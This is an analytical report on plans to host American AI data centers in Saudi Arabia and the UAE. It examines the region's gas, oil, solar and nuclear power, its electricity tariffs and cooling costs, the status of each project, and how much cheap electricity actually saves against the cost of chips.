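# Cheap Gulf Energy and the Debate over Building American AI Data Centers Abroad

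## The proposal to build American AI data centers in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) want to host very large data centers for American artificial intelligence companies. They offer desert land, money from state funds, and electricity from natural gas, solar farms and, in the UAE, nuclear reactors. The largest project, a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, dates from President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. American supporters say that building in the Gulf would avoid power shortages and local opposition at home. Critics reply that the shortage is smaller than it looks, and that chips and models in the Gulf are exposed to theft, political pressure and attack.

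### The argument

The case for building in the Gulf is a chain of claims, and it is only as good as the weakest of them:

1. Developing and running AI takes gigawatts of electricity, and the need is growing quickly.
2. Data centers in the United States have to wait for that much power.
3. The Gulf states can supply it sooner and more cheaply, and they have land and money as well.
4. The savings outweigh the cost and risk of building far from home.
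5. American companies will therefore put a substantial share of their computing in the Gulf, and Washington should approve the chips for it.

*If Compute is the New Oil*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that data centers used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, a share projected to triple by 2028. It attributes the growing pressure to locate compute (computing capacity, mostly specialized chips, for training and running AI models) abroad to permits and grid connections that are not keeping up.

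A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. It equals 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Energy is power added up over time, measured in gigawatt-hours (GWh). A site drawing 1 GW around the clock uses 24 GWh a day and 8,760 GWh a year. A grid operator needs the power figure to tell whether the lines and power stations can carry the load at a given moment, while the energy figure determines the bill. Developers describe data centers by power because it limits how many chips a site can run, but their figures are not always comparable. Some count only the power used by computing equipment, called IT power, and others include cooling and everything else on the site.

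The dispute about the United States is over time to power, the wait between choosing a site and receiving enough electricity to run it. A company with billions of dollars of chips on order may care more about this wait than about the price of electricity, since idle chips earn nothing. Some developers shorten the wait with behind-the-meter power, which is generated at the data center for its own use and lets it start up without a full grid connection. The more widely American companies can do this, the less they need to build in the Gulf.

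The plan's central premise, according to Marks in *The Landlord Question*, an analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI), is that the Gulf can turn cheap energy into computing faster than its competitors. State capital and quick permits help, as does available land in Saudi Arabia. Marks judges the plan ambitious but plausible. Another AGSI analysis traces the capital to decades of surplus oil and gas revenue, which built some of the world's largest sovereign (state-owned) wealth funds. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could consume power equal to a quarter of current Emirati demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, so the Gulf is mostly promising to build new supply quickly rather than offering unused capacity.

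Cheap power also has to noticeably reduce the total cost of ownership, which is everything a company spends to build and run a data center over its life. That total includes buildings and chips, and Gulf electricity doesn't make an Nvidia chip cheaper. The data centers also need enough customers. Marks points out that the leading American AI companies have already committed most of their training compute through 2027 to suppliers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and doubts that the remaining Western demand is large enough to fill the data centers the Gulf is building.

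Even someone who accepts the whole economic case could oppose the projects on security grounds. Licensed chips might reach buyers whom Washington has not approved, or customers in a rival country might rent them remotely. The host state gains some power over whatever runs in the data center. Missiles could also hit the sites, a risk that became a practical concern in 2026.

### Training, inference and model weights

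AI companies use data centers to train models and to run them. In training, many chips work together to adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it. Inference also requires the weights, so a data center in Abu Dhabi that only answered customers' questions would still hold a copy of the model.

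Inference is easier to move abroad than frontier training. Marks describes it as price-sensitive work that can move between data centers and does not need the best chips, though Gulf sites would compete for it with established ones in Virginia, Dublin and Singapore. Distance matters for some uses because it adds latency, the delay between a request and its answer. The handful of companies running multibillion-dollar frontier training jobs need current chips, access to the next generation, and confidence in the law that governs the resulting model weights. Marks finds that the announced training partnerships in the Gulf amount to little and that the volume of inference contracts is substantially larger.

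The official launch statement for the main Emirati project, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), fits that pattern, promising fast inference without mentioning training. But inference can also be sensitive work. Researchers run a great deal of it while developing new models, and the term "frontier compute" covers the clusters they use for it.

### The companies

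- G42 is the Abu Dhabi AI company that leads the Emirati projects. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it, according to a Reuters report, The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).
- Khazna Data Centers, a G42 subsidiary, builds the sites.
- Humain is the Saudi counterpart. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's $900 billion sovereign wealth fund, established it in May 2025.
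- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the main American customer in Abu Dhabi.
- Oracle, an American software and cloud company, is to operate the Abu Dhabi cluster together with OpenAI.
- Microsoft is a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large cloud data centers, as Amazon and Google also are. It paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, as GDN Online reported.
- xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX.
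- Nvidia designs the chips for most of these projects. Washington controls exports of the most advanced ones, but G42 can buy them without a license until 2027, under a status that Saudi Arabia did not yet have in September 2026, according to Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*.

The Gulf companies may change ownership. Hancock reports that G42 executives have held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake, and that Humain is preparing to list its shares.

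Marks describes the Saudi role as that of a landlord, who owns the building, supplies the power and writes the lease, while the tenant brings the chips, the models and the customers. In the Abu Dhabi project, the landlord would probably also own the chips, which are the most valuable equipment in the building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's database of large data centers, lists G42 as the chips' likely owner and OpenAI as their user.

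### What exists so far

Gulf announcements cover targets, building sites, finished buildings and working data centers. The table below shows where the main projects stood in early December 2026. Stargate UAE is part of the larger campus, and the xAI site probably counts toward Humain's targets, so adding up the rows would count some capacity twice.

| Project | Planned capacity | Owner or developer | American tenant | Status |
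|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | G42, leading a consortium | OpenAI and Oracle in the first gigawatt | First gigawatt partly built (next row). The other 4 GW: announced |
| Stargate UAE, inside the campus | 1 GW | G42, through Khazna | OpenAI, with Oracle as joint operator | Completed: two buildings for 200 MW, entering commissioning. Running: none known. The other 800 MW: next phase mobilizing |
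| Humain's national program | 1.9 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | Humain | xAI, and an unnamed customer for 50 MW | Mostly targets. Under construction: first 100 MW at Oxagon. Out to tender: 100 MW in Riyadh |
| xAI site, Saudi Arabia | 500 MW | xAI and Humain | xAI | Announced in November 2025, with no public report of construction |
| Microsoft in the UAE | $15.2 billion over 2023–2029, including a 200 MW expansion | Microsoft, with Khazna building the expansion | Microsoft | Chips already in the country. First part of the expansion due by the end of 2026 |

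Sources differ on what the "first phase" of the Abu Dhabi campus includes. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it is a 1 GW data center. In *UAE–US AI Campus*, Nagraj (2026) reported on December 8 that the first phase was complete, referring to two buildings totaling 200 MW, or 4 percent of the planned campus.

The facility is complete but only now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other systems before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Epoch AI's entry, updated on November 23, put current IT power at zero. That figure is weak evidence by itself because the latest satellite image behind the entry was a year old, but it is consistent with the news about commissioning. No public evidence so far shows the site doing computing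 work for OpenAI or anyone else.

The schedule has slipped slightly. The first 200 MW was due in 2026, according to the launch statement of May 2025. In December 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund that backs G42, narrowed this to the third quarter, Kamel reported in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. By the following June it was expected before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*. Finishing two buildings in eighteen months would still be quick for a project that began clearing land in June 2025 and then went through a war.

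It is less clear when the remaining 800 MW will be finished. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the full gigawatt will be running in January 2028, with computing power equal to about 2 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $37.9 billion, while Reuters gives $30 billion. Epoch AI's optimistic case had eight more buildings starting together in December 2025, and its median estimate allowed for the starts to be staggered over some months. If crews are only now mobilizing for the next phase, it is already about a year late. If all eight buildings were begun today and built at the pace of the first two, they would be finished around the middle of 2028. In October 2025, G42 forecast that the whole cluster would take three years, and late 2028 now looks like the safer guess.

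The plan beyond the first gigawatt is in doubt. Reuters reported in September that, after Iranian attacks on Gulf data centers, the rest of the campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

Microsoft's program is older and less conspicuous. By November 2025 the company had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft G42 announce 200 megawatt UAE data center expansion*. An A100 has about a third of an H100's speed, so this is equivalent to about 7,000 H100s, compared with the 253,000 that Epoch AI projects for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. About $10 billion of the program's $15.2 billion headline figure is capital spending, according to Microsoft's published breakdown, and much of the rest is the G42 stake and local running costs.

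Saudi Arabia has larger targets but has made less progress toward them. Data centers of all kinds in the kingdom had a total capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, Hancock reports. Humain's goal for 2030 is four times that total, and the company says it remains on schedule despite the war. Its most visible site is at Oxagon, the industrial district of the Neom development on the Red Sea. Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have begun work there on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives a planned total of only 360 MW, opening in stages from late 2027. The two figures may describe different parts of the same site. In Riyadh, Humain is still seeking a contractor for a 100 MW facility that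 could later double in size, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

Customer deals are in the tens of megawatts. Nebius, a Dutch company, has a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at Neom. An American customer, so far unnamed, is to take 50 MW of the 84 MW that Humain and Nvidia are adding, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

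The one large American commitment in Saudi Arabia is xAI's. Musk announced the 500 MW site at an investment forum in Washington, where he appeared with Nvidia's chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that Musk's SpaceX had 3.6 GW under construction in November 2026 and was aiming for about 13 GW in 2027. *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers* (Occhino, 2026) describes the company's plans for $74 billion of campuses in Texas and Arizona, with a gas plant and 6 GW of power from the grid. The Saudi site, if xAI builds it, would equal about 4 percent of SpaceX's 2027 target.

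## How Saudi Arabia and the UAE would power the campuses

Argus Media reported in May 2025 that the Abu Dhabi campus will use nuclear, solar and gas power. Saudi Arabia has no nuclear plant and still burns a lot of oil to generate electricity. It may need another 2.5 to 5 GW of generating capacity by 2030 to meet its data center targets, according to *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026).

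In both countries, a state company buys the output of new power stations under contracts that often last about 25 years, and the firms that build the stations borrow against those contracts. In Abu Dhabi the buyer is the Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC). Utilities then resell the power at a tariff that the government sets.

People who call Gulf power cheap usually mean the tariff, which is the price a data center pays for electricity. The country's cost of adding supply to serve that data center is quite different. It includes the money spent on plants and lines, plus the fuel, valued at what it would have earned elsewhere.

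### Gas and oil

Gas provided 70 percent of the electricity in the Middle East and North Africa in 2024 and oil another 20 percent, according to the International Energy Agency's *A cornerstone of global energy supply and, increasingly, demand*. The Gulf governments control the fields through their national oil companies, Saudi Aramco and Abu Dhabi's ADNOC, and set the price power stations pay for fuel, traditionally well below the market price. Gas remains cheap by international standards even where governments are cutting the subsidy, according to *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander 2026), a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute.

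The low price that power stations pay for gas doesn't measure what the gas is worth. Gas burned at home can't be exported or used to make fertilizer and petrochemicals, and the lost income is its opportunity cost. An efficient modern gas plant needs about 6.5 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas per megawatt-hour. If the state charges $2 per MMBtu, fuel costs about 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). If the same gas would have earned $8 per MMBtu abroad after shipping costs, the fuel is worth about 5.2 cents per kWh. The export value also changes with gas prices, which rose sharply from the end of February 2026, when the Iran war began, and were still high in June, according to Singapore's energy regulator, EMA (2026). An exporter benefits from high prices only while its tankers can sail.

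The UAE exports liquefied gas by tanker but also imports gas from Qatar through the Dolphin pipeline. It has done so since 2007, buying roughly 2 billion cubic feet a day in normal times at prices far below the world market. The original agreement runs to 2032, well within the working life of any plant now under construction. Efficient gas plants use about 150 million cubic feet a day per gigawatt, so running the whole 5 GW campus on gas would take about 750 million, more than a third of what the pipeline carries. Qatar could sell that extra gas by tanker instead, so it has little reason to supply it at the old price.

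Supporters of the Gulf projects tend to start with the region's natural gas. The six Gulf monarchies hold 21.4 percent of the world's reserves (Soliman 2025, *From Crude to Compute*). But more than half of that belongs to Qatar, and reserves need wells, processing plants and pipelines before they can be used to generate power.

Saudi Arabia does not export gas, so the opportunity cost of using it to power a data center is the oil that the gas could have replaced in other power plants. Oil supplied 41 percent of the country's power in 2022 and gas 58 percent. The government wants to stop burning oil that it could sell, and is converting or retiring 23 GW of oil-fired capacity in favor of gas, according to Argus Media. A barrel of oil yields a little under 0.6 megawatt-hours in an old steam plant, so at $70 a barrel the oil is worth about 12 cents per kWh of electricity generated. Until the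 last oil-fired plants close, that is arguably the true fuel cost of any large new load in the kingdom.

Replacing the 23 GW of plants with efficient gas plants would alone take about 1.7 billion cubic feet of gas a day, assuming they run at half their capacity on average. Aramco's main new source, the Jafurah shale field, had a target of 2 billion cubic feet a day by 2030. Solar power will cover part of the need, but data centers would still have to compete with the new plants for gas.

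Saudi Arabia's gas supply tightened in 2026. Much of its gas comes from the same wells as its oil, so the kingdom lost gas when the war curbed oil exports and it shut oilfields. Analysts expected it to burn more imported fuel oil over the summer, according to Reuters' *Saudi Arabia Turns to Fuel Oil for Power as Gas Supply Tightens*.

New gas plants can be built fairly quickly. Abu Dhabi's state power company, Taqa, received construction bids for a 1 GW plant at Al Dhafra in September 2024 and expects to have it running in 2027. The plant costs $980 million and has a 24-year contract with EWEC, according to the energy newsletter MEES. The companies say it will supply data centers. It is an open-cycle plant, which means it wastes the heat in its exhaust. Such plants are cheap and quick to build but burn roughly 50% more gas than efficient ones, so they make more sense as backup than as a source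 of constant power. Al Dhafra appears to be the first part of a larger plan. In September 2024, Abu Dhabi was preparing to buy about 5 GW of gas-fired capacity, mainly for its AI strategy, according to MEED's *Abu Dhabi plans 5GW gas-fired projects* (2024).

Equipment shortages may delay the rest of the power supply. Gas turbine makers have unprecedented backlogs, and buyers of high-voltage transformers wait more than two years, according to *AI and Energy* (Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Saudi energy research center KAPSARC. State ownership speeds up permits and access to land, but not equipment deliveries, because Gulf utilities order from the same few factories as American developers.

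### Solar power by day and by night

The Gulf's cost advantage is hardest to dispute in solar power. Governments auction long-term contracts to the developer that accepts the lowest price per kilowatt-hour. In October 2025 the Saudi state buyer awarded the 1.4 GW Najran solar project at 1.1 cents, the second-lowest solar price ever, Alexander reports. The record, 1.04 cents, belongs to an earlier Saudi project at Al-Shuaiba. In the same 2025 round, the Dawadmi wind farm set a world record low for wind power at 1.33 cents.

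Those prices cover power only while the sun shines or the wind blows, so no data center can run on that power alone. Saudi Arabia is also far behind schedule. It aims for 130 GW of renewable capacity by 2030, but only 12.3 GW was connected to the grid when the Dawadmi contract was signed, according to Argus Media.

In Abu Dhabi, the state-owned renewable energy company Masdar is building 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries, which together should deliver 1 GW around the clock. An executive at EWEC, the state utility, told pv magazine (2025) that the batteries let the utility buy the output much as it would from a conventional power station. Alexander notes that the government first intended the plant to power hydrogen and ammonia production for export, then reassigned it mainly to data centers.

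The panels need a rated capacity far above one gigawatt because they must also charge the batteries for the night. A constant gigawatt uses 24 GWh a day, and charging and discharging waste roughly 2 GWh, so the panels must produce about 26 GWh. In a sunny desert, panels average perhaps 20 to 25 percent of their rated output over day and night, so 5.2 GW of them yield 25 to 31 GWh. For about ten hours, the panels can carry the load directly and charge the batteries with the surplus. The batteries supply the other 14 hours, or 14 GWh. A 19 GWh battery covers that with some room for aging and cloudy mornings.

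The margin is therefore thin over a year and probably disappears in winter. Before the launch, industry sources cited in MEED's *Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants* (2024) said a plant of about this size would supply 1 GW around the clock between April and October. One of them described the Al Dhafra gas plant as its backup. A company statement on Zawya is more generous, crediting the project with "up to 1GW of baseload power every day," though "up to" seems to allow for less. The winter gap should be easy to fill, since air conditioners are off and gas plants across the country stand idle. But the solar project and the Al Dhafra plant together provide one dependable gigawatt, not two, because the gas plant serves as backup.

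The solar project costs $6.1 billion, six times as much as the gas plant, though it needs no fuel. Spread over 25 years at 7 percent interest, that comes to about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour of steady supply. With cheaper state-backed loans, at 5 percent over 30 years, it would be about 4.5 cents. Neither figure includes maintenance or replacement batteries. Masdar advertises a "globally competitive tariff" but gives no number, so the actual price is unknown. On these estimates, solar with batteries costs about four to five times the Najran price and is cheaper than gas only if the gas is valued near its export price.

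Construction began in October 2025, and Masdar has since financed the project with $5.1 billion from 13 banks and $1 billion of its own. It expects the plant to start operating in 2027. Two Chinese companies, BYD and Sungrow, are supplying the batteries, although Masdar originally named a third, CATL, as the only supplier, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Masdar reaches financial close on ‘round-the-clock’ hybrid solar project with 19GWh BESS*. Sungrow (2026) announced its 7.5 GWh share only in May, which leaves little time for delays before the plant is due the following year. No data center had a published supply agreement with the project when the financing closed.

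### Nuclear power

The UAE's Barakah plant has four 1.4 GW reactors, totaling 5.6 GW, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide. A state nuclear company owns the plant and sells its power to the state buyer under a long-term contract. Reactors suit data centers because they run day and night in any weather. Barakah was cheap for a nuclear plant. Alexander cites an estimate of about $5 million per megawatt, less than a third of what the newest American reactor cost per megawatt.

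The UAE's Barakah nuclear plant appears to have no spare output. Its four reactors produce roughly 40 terawatt-hours a year, about a quarter of the country's electricity, and homes, offices and factories already use it. The Emirates Water and Electricity Company could sign a contract that assigns some of this output to the campus, and the tenant could then describe its power as nuclear. But the other customers would still need electricity, which would mostly come from gas. In that sense, a new data center in Abu Dhabi runs on gas or new solar, even if it has a contract for nuclear power.

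More reactors would change this, but not soon. Work on the UAE's Barakah plant started in 2012, and its fourth unit entered service in 2024. Argus Media reports that nuclear power remains a long-term option in Saudi Arabia. Any new reactor in either country would start operating in the late 2030s at the earliest, long after the dates in the campus plans.

### Heat, water and the summer peak

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and removing that heat takes more energy in Abu Dhabi than in Oregon. The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.5, a site uses another half a kilowatt-hour on cooling and other overhead for every kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses.

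Alexander puts the Gulf's average power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total power to the power its computing equipment uses, at about 1.8, compared with 1.54 worldwide. KAPSARC's paper lists Saudi figures from 1.5 to 2.1. Most of these sites are conventional air-cooled data centers, and an AI campus with liquid cooling should have a lower PUE. Alshehri and colleagues assume 1.5 for Saudi AI sites and 1.3 with the best equipment, while 1.1 is typical in cool climates. For a gigawatt of chips, a PUE of 1.5 requires 400 MW more supply than a PUE of 1.1. It also reduces the benefit of the low tariff, because electricity bought at 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour ends up costing 7.2 cents for each kilowatt-hour used for computing.

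Cooling by evaporating water can reduce electricity use, but a one-megawatt site can use as much as 25.5 million liters of water a year this way, according to a figure that Alshehri and colleagues cite. At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus would use about 70,000 cubic meters a day. Some Gulf states get up to 90 percent of their water from desalination, according to DNV's *Energy Transition Outlook 2026* (2026), so nearly all of the cooling water would be desalinated seawater, which costs money to produce.

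Desalinating water for cooling would add only about 1 percent to a gigawatt campus's power use, since modern desalination takes 3 to 4 kWh per cubic meter. A more serious drawback is that the campus would depend on desalination plants as well as power stations. Closed-loop systems avoid this problem by recirculating the same liquid, but they use more electricity in hot weather. They are probably still the better choice for a country with plentiful sun and little fresh water.

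Summer demand is harder to manage. Almost every Gulf household has air conditioning, compared with a quarter across the wider region, according to AGSI. Air conditioning and desalination are on course to account for half of peak electricity demand in the Middle East and North Africa, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Air-conditioning and desalination to drive half of peak electricity demand in MENA*. Utilities have to build enough capacity for the hottest days, and much of it stands idle in winter.

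A data center draws nearly constant power, so for most of the year it makes good use of these idle plants. On an August evening, it needs its full gigawatt, plus the most cooling of the year, when everyone else's demand is also highest. The sun has set by then, so solar power helps only if it has been stored in batteries. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that operators could postpone less urgent computing at such times. Reducing the load on even a few dozen evenings would spare a utility from building plants it would hardly need the rest of the year. A tenant would probably not agree to leave its chips idle without a large discount.

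Demand from other users is also growing. The Middle East and North Africa will add more than 300 GW of generating capacity over the next ten years, three times Saudi Arabia's current total capacity, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is surging across the Middle East and North Africa*. Data center developers will compete with those projects for turbines, transformers and crews.

### The Saudi tariff and who pays the difference

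The best-known Saudi electricity prices, from KAPSARC's paper, are 18 halalas (4.8 cents) per kWh for cloud computing companies and 20 halalas (5.3 cents) for industry. According to a footnote, the paper used these two tariffs because no others were public. The government has not yet decided what AI data centers will pay, so the 4.8-cent price for a gigawatt campus is an assumption.

The price is also a political decision, since the Council of Ministers approved the reduced cloud tariff to attract the industry, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reduces power tariff to boost cloud computing* (2021). A company has to register with the Saudi communications regulator, CST, and apply for the tariff, according to CST's *Electricity consumption tariff requirements*. Marks credits KAPSARC with an estimate that cheap Saudi power cuts the total cost of ownership by 30 percent. The KAPSARC paper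 contains that figure but takes it from a keynote speech by the chief executive of Humain, a company that needs customers for its data centers.

The table below compares the tariffs with the cost of supply. The gas and oil rows and the estimate for solar with batteries come from the rough calculations above.

| Electricity or fuel | Cents per kWh | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Najran solar | 1.1 | Auction price, daytime only |
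| Gas at $2 per MMBtu | 1.3 | Fuel alone, at a low state price |
| Dawadmi wind | 1.33 | Auction price, when the wind blows |
| Saudi cloud tariff | 4.8 | What the customer pays |
| Gas at $8 per MMBtu | 5.2 | Fuel alone, at an export value |
| Saudi industrial tariff | 5.3 | What the customer pays |
| Abu Dhabi solar with batteries | 4.5 to 6 | Construction and financing, for nearly constant supply |
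| Oil at $70 a barrel | 12 | Fuel alone, in an old steam plant |

The 4.8-cent tariff is well above the cost of daytime solar and of gas at a low state price. It is roughly equal to the cost of solar with batteries, and well below the value of the oil that the kingdom still burns. Whether the tariff is a subsidy depends on which of these supplies the next data center uses.

Alshehri and colleagues estimate that in a high-growth case, data centers could use 42.2 TWh in 2030, or 11.6 percent of Saudi electricity demand, up from 0.85 percent in 2024. They calculate a data center's annual electricity use by multiplying its computing capacity by the share of that capacity in use, the PUE, and the 8,760 hours in a year. The high-growth case assumes 3,050 MW of AI capacity, with 80 percent in use and a PUE of 1.5, which would use 32 TWh. Another 1,050 MW of ordinary data centers would add 10 TWh.

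The high case assumes that every announced project is finished by 2030. The same paper has a moderate case of 2,000 MW and 5.5 percent, based on projects already in permitting or early construction. It also has a case without an AI boom, at 2.8 percent, which the researchers call a credible basis for planning. The current national target, which Al-Kinani reports as 3 GW, would be about 8 percent by the same method. Given how little Humain has built so far, the moderate case looks more likely than the high one.

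The estimate that data centers would account for 11.6 percent of Saudi electricity demand is slightly off because it uses an older forecast of total demand. KAPSARC's *Study finds unprecedented change in demand for electricity in Saudi Arabia* forecasts national demand of 365.4 TWh by 2030, only about 32 TWh more than in 2024. The high case for data centers would add 39 TWh by itself, so both can be right only if everyone else in the country uses less electricity than today. If the AI projects go ahead, the kingdom will need more power than forecast, and the data centers' share will be somewhat below 11.6 percent.

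A subsidy on 1 percent of electricity demand can go unnoticed because the plants and lines already exist, the extra fuel is negligible, and the tariff reflects the average cost of what the country built long ago. Marks argues that at 11 percent the subsidy may become a fiscal liability, because supply on that scale needs new generation, transmission and desalination, and the state would have to absorb the difference between tariff and cost or pass it on to utilities, industry or households. The cost per unit rises along with the volume. Each cent of difference per kilowatt-hour came to $28 million a year at the 2024 volume and would come to $422 million in the high case. If the extra load kept oil-fired plants running, the difference would be about 7 cents on fuel alone, or $3 billion a year in the high case.

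Saudi Arabia could afford $3 billion a year. Its 2026 budget is around $350 billion, with a deficit of about $44 billion. But that is a lot to spend on making electricity cheap for foreign AI companies, and the cost would recur every year the tariff stayed the same. Marks also notes that the state is already funding several sides of the project, so it is partly paying itself: its wealth fund finances Humain, its infrastructure fund has committed $1.2 billion, and its energy ministry is building the power supply.

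A developer signing a 15-year lease might worry more about future tariff increases than about today's tariff. Gulf governments have raised energy prices they control. The Saudi diesel price rose by 53 percent in 2024, 44 percent in 2025 and 7.8 percent in January 2026, MEES reports. Bahrain is raising its industrial gas price by 50 cents a year for four years to bring it closer to cost, according to The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Government Announces Natural Gas and Fuel Pricing Updates*. A large tenant should probably ask for a fixed price in its contract.

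### Five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi

For the UAE, Zanon puts the full campus's consumption at a quarter of current national electricity demand. The calculation supports this. Running continuously at 5 GW, the campus would use 43.8 TWh a year, slightly more than the output of the Barakah nuclear plant, which supplies a quarter of the country's electricity. At 80 percent of full load, the campus's share would be about a fifth. If the 5 GW covered only computing equipment, cooling could push the share above a third.

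A quarter of demand, all from a single customer, is more than twice the share in KAPSARC's high case. Each cent of subsidy per kilowatt-hour would cost about $440 million a year at full load. In the UAE, most of that would move from one state-linked company to another, since EWEC sells the power and G42 leads the campus. The country would lose money only to the extent that G42 passed the saving on to OpenAI and other tenants through lower rent, which is the purpose of offering cheap energy.

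For Abu Dhabi, building the supply is harder than paying for it. *Abu Dhabi's power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the emirate expects its demand to double by 2050 and its installed capacity to reach 50 GW. That doubling amounts to demand growth of about 3 percent a year. A campus that went from 200 MW to 5 GW within a decade would need its supply to grow much faster.

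So far the dedicated supply covers about a fifth of the campus. EWEC, Taqa and Masdar have announced 36 billion dirhams ($9.8 billion) of investment, according to Zawya. The solar project and the Al Dhafra gas plant account for about 26 billion, and most of the rest is presumably for the grid. The two projects together can support one dependable gigawatt from 2027, which matches the planned size of Stargate UAE. Until then, the existing grid should be able to carry the first 200 MW. The other four gigawatts would need either several more such projects or both the additional gas plants that Abu Dhabi was considering in 2024 and the gas to run them.

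The power also has to reach the campuses. Saudi Arabia plans to extend its transmission lines from 96,500 km in 2024 to 160,000 km by 2030 and add more than 400 substations, according to Alshehri and colleagues. Argus Media reported that the Emirati energy minister, Suhail Al Mazrouei, complained in 2025 of too little planning and investment to replace old grids. The UAE can get some power from its neighbors through the network that links the Gulf states. That network should be able to transfer about 3.5 GW to the UAE by early 2027, but trade across borders is still small, according to Chambers. The neighbors also have the same summers, so they will need their own power stations on the hottest evenings.

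## What cheaper electricity saves on a gigawatt of AI computing

Chips are so expensive that electricity makes up only a small part of an AI data center's cost. At the Saudi cloud tariff, a site drawing one gigawatt all year would pay about $370 million less than at the average American industrial price. That saving is about 5 percent of the site's annual cost, before counting the extra power needed for cooling in a hot climate. An American site that starts up four months sooner can therefore be the better investment, even if it pays almost twice as much for power.

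### The electricity bill

Five numbers determine what a data center pays for electricity in a year:

Annual electricity cost = chip load × PUE × hours × utilization × price

The chip load is the most power the computing equipment can draw, and multiplying it by the PUE adds cooling and other overhead. Utilization is the equipment's average draw as a share of that maximum, and it accounts for the time chips spend running below full power.

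A site that draws a constant 1 GW, including cooling, uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year. At 9 cents per kWh, which Marks gives as roughly the American industrial average, its annual bill is $788 million. At the Saudi cloud tariff of 4.8 cents, the bill is $420 million, a saving of $368 million. The price G42 will pay in Abu Dhabi is not public, so this estimate uses the Saudi tariff for both countries.

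This comparison overstates the Gulf's advantage, because a gigawatt there runs fewer chips. In cool weather, fans and pumps can carry a data center's heat outside. When the outside air is hotter than the cooling liquid, removing the heat takes compressors like those in a household air conditioner, which use much more power. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.14 for an American AI site, while Alshehri and colleagues use 1.5 for Saudi ones. At those values, a gigawatt of site power supports 877 MW of computing equipment in the United States and 667 MW in Saudi Arabia.

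Electricity costs the American site 10.3 cents (9 × 1.14) for each kilowatt-hour that reaches the chips, and the Saudi site 7.2 cents. The Saudi tariff is 47 percent lower, but the bill for the same computing is only 30 percent lower. With the best cooling equipment and a PUE of 1.3, the Saudi figure falls to 6.2 cents. At a PUE of 2.1, the top of the Saudi range, it is 10.1 cents, almost as high as the American figure.

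The American average price is also a little high, since developers choose states with cheap power. Epoch AI weights state prices by where companies are building data centers and gets 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price and Epoch's assumed 71 percent utilization, a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $591 million a year to power in the United States. The same equipment in Saudi Arabia would cost $448 million at a PUE of 1.5, or $388 million at 1.3. The realistic saving is therefore about $140 million to $200 million a year, roughly half the simple estimate or less.

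### The cost of the chips and buildings

Reuters, in The Straits Times, puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. Spread evenly over five years, a plausible working life for AI chips, that is $6 billion a year. Electricity at the American price brings the total to $6.8 billion, and the $368 million saving is 5.4 percent of it. The total leaves out interest, staff and maintenance, which would all make the percentage smaller.

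It is unclear what the $30 billion covers. The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in January that the project would cost "more than $30 billion," according to Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*. Cabral applies the figure to the whole 5 GW campus and gives no breakdown. That would be $6 million per megawatt, which might pay for empty buildings but certainly not for the chips.

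The reported figure makes more sense if it covers only the first gigawatt. A gigawatt of servers typically costs $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt when measured by the site's total power, including cooling. The reported figure could therefore be either the full cost of a site that draws 1 GW in total or the hardware cost alone for a site with 1 GW of servers.

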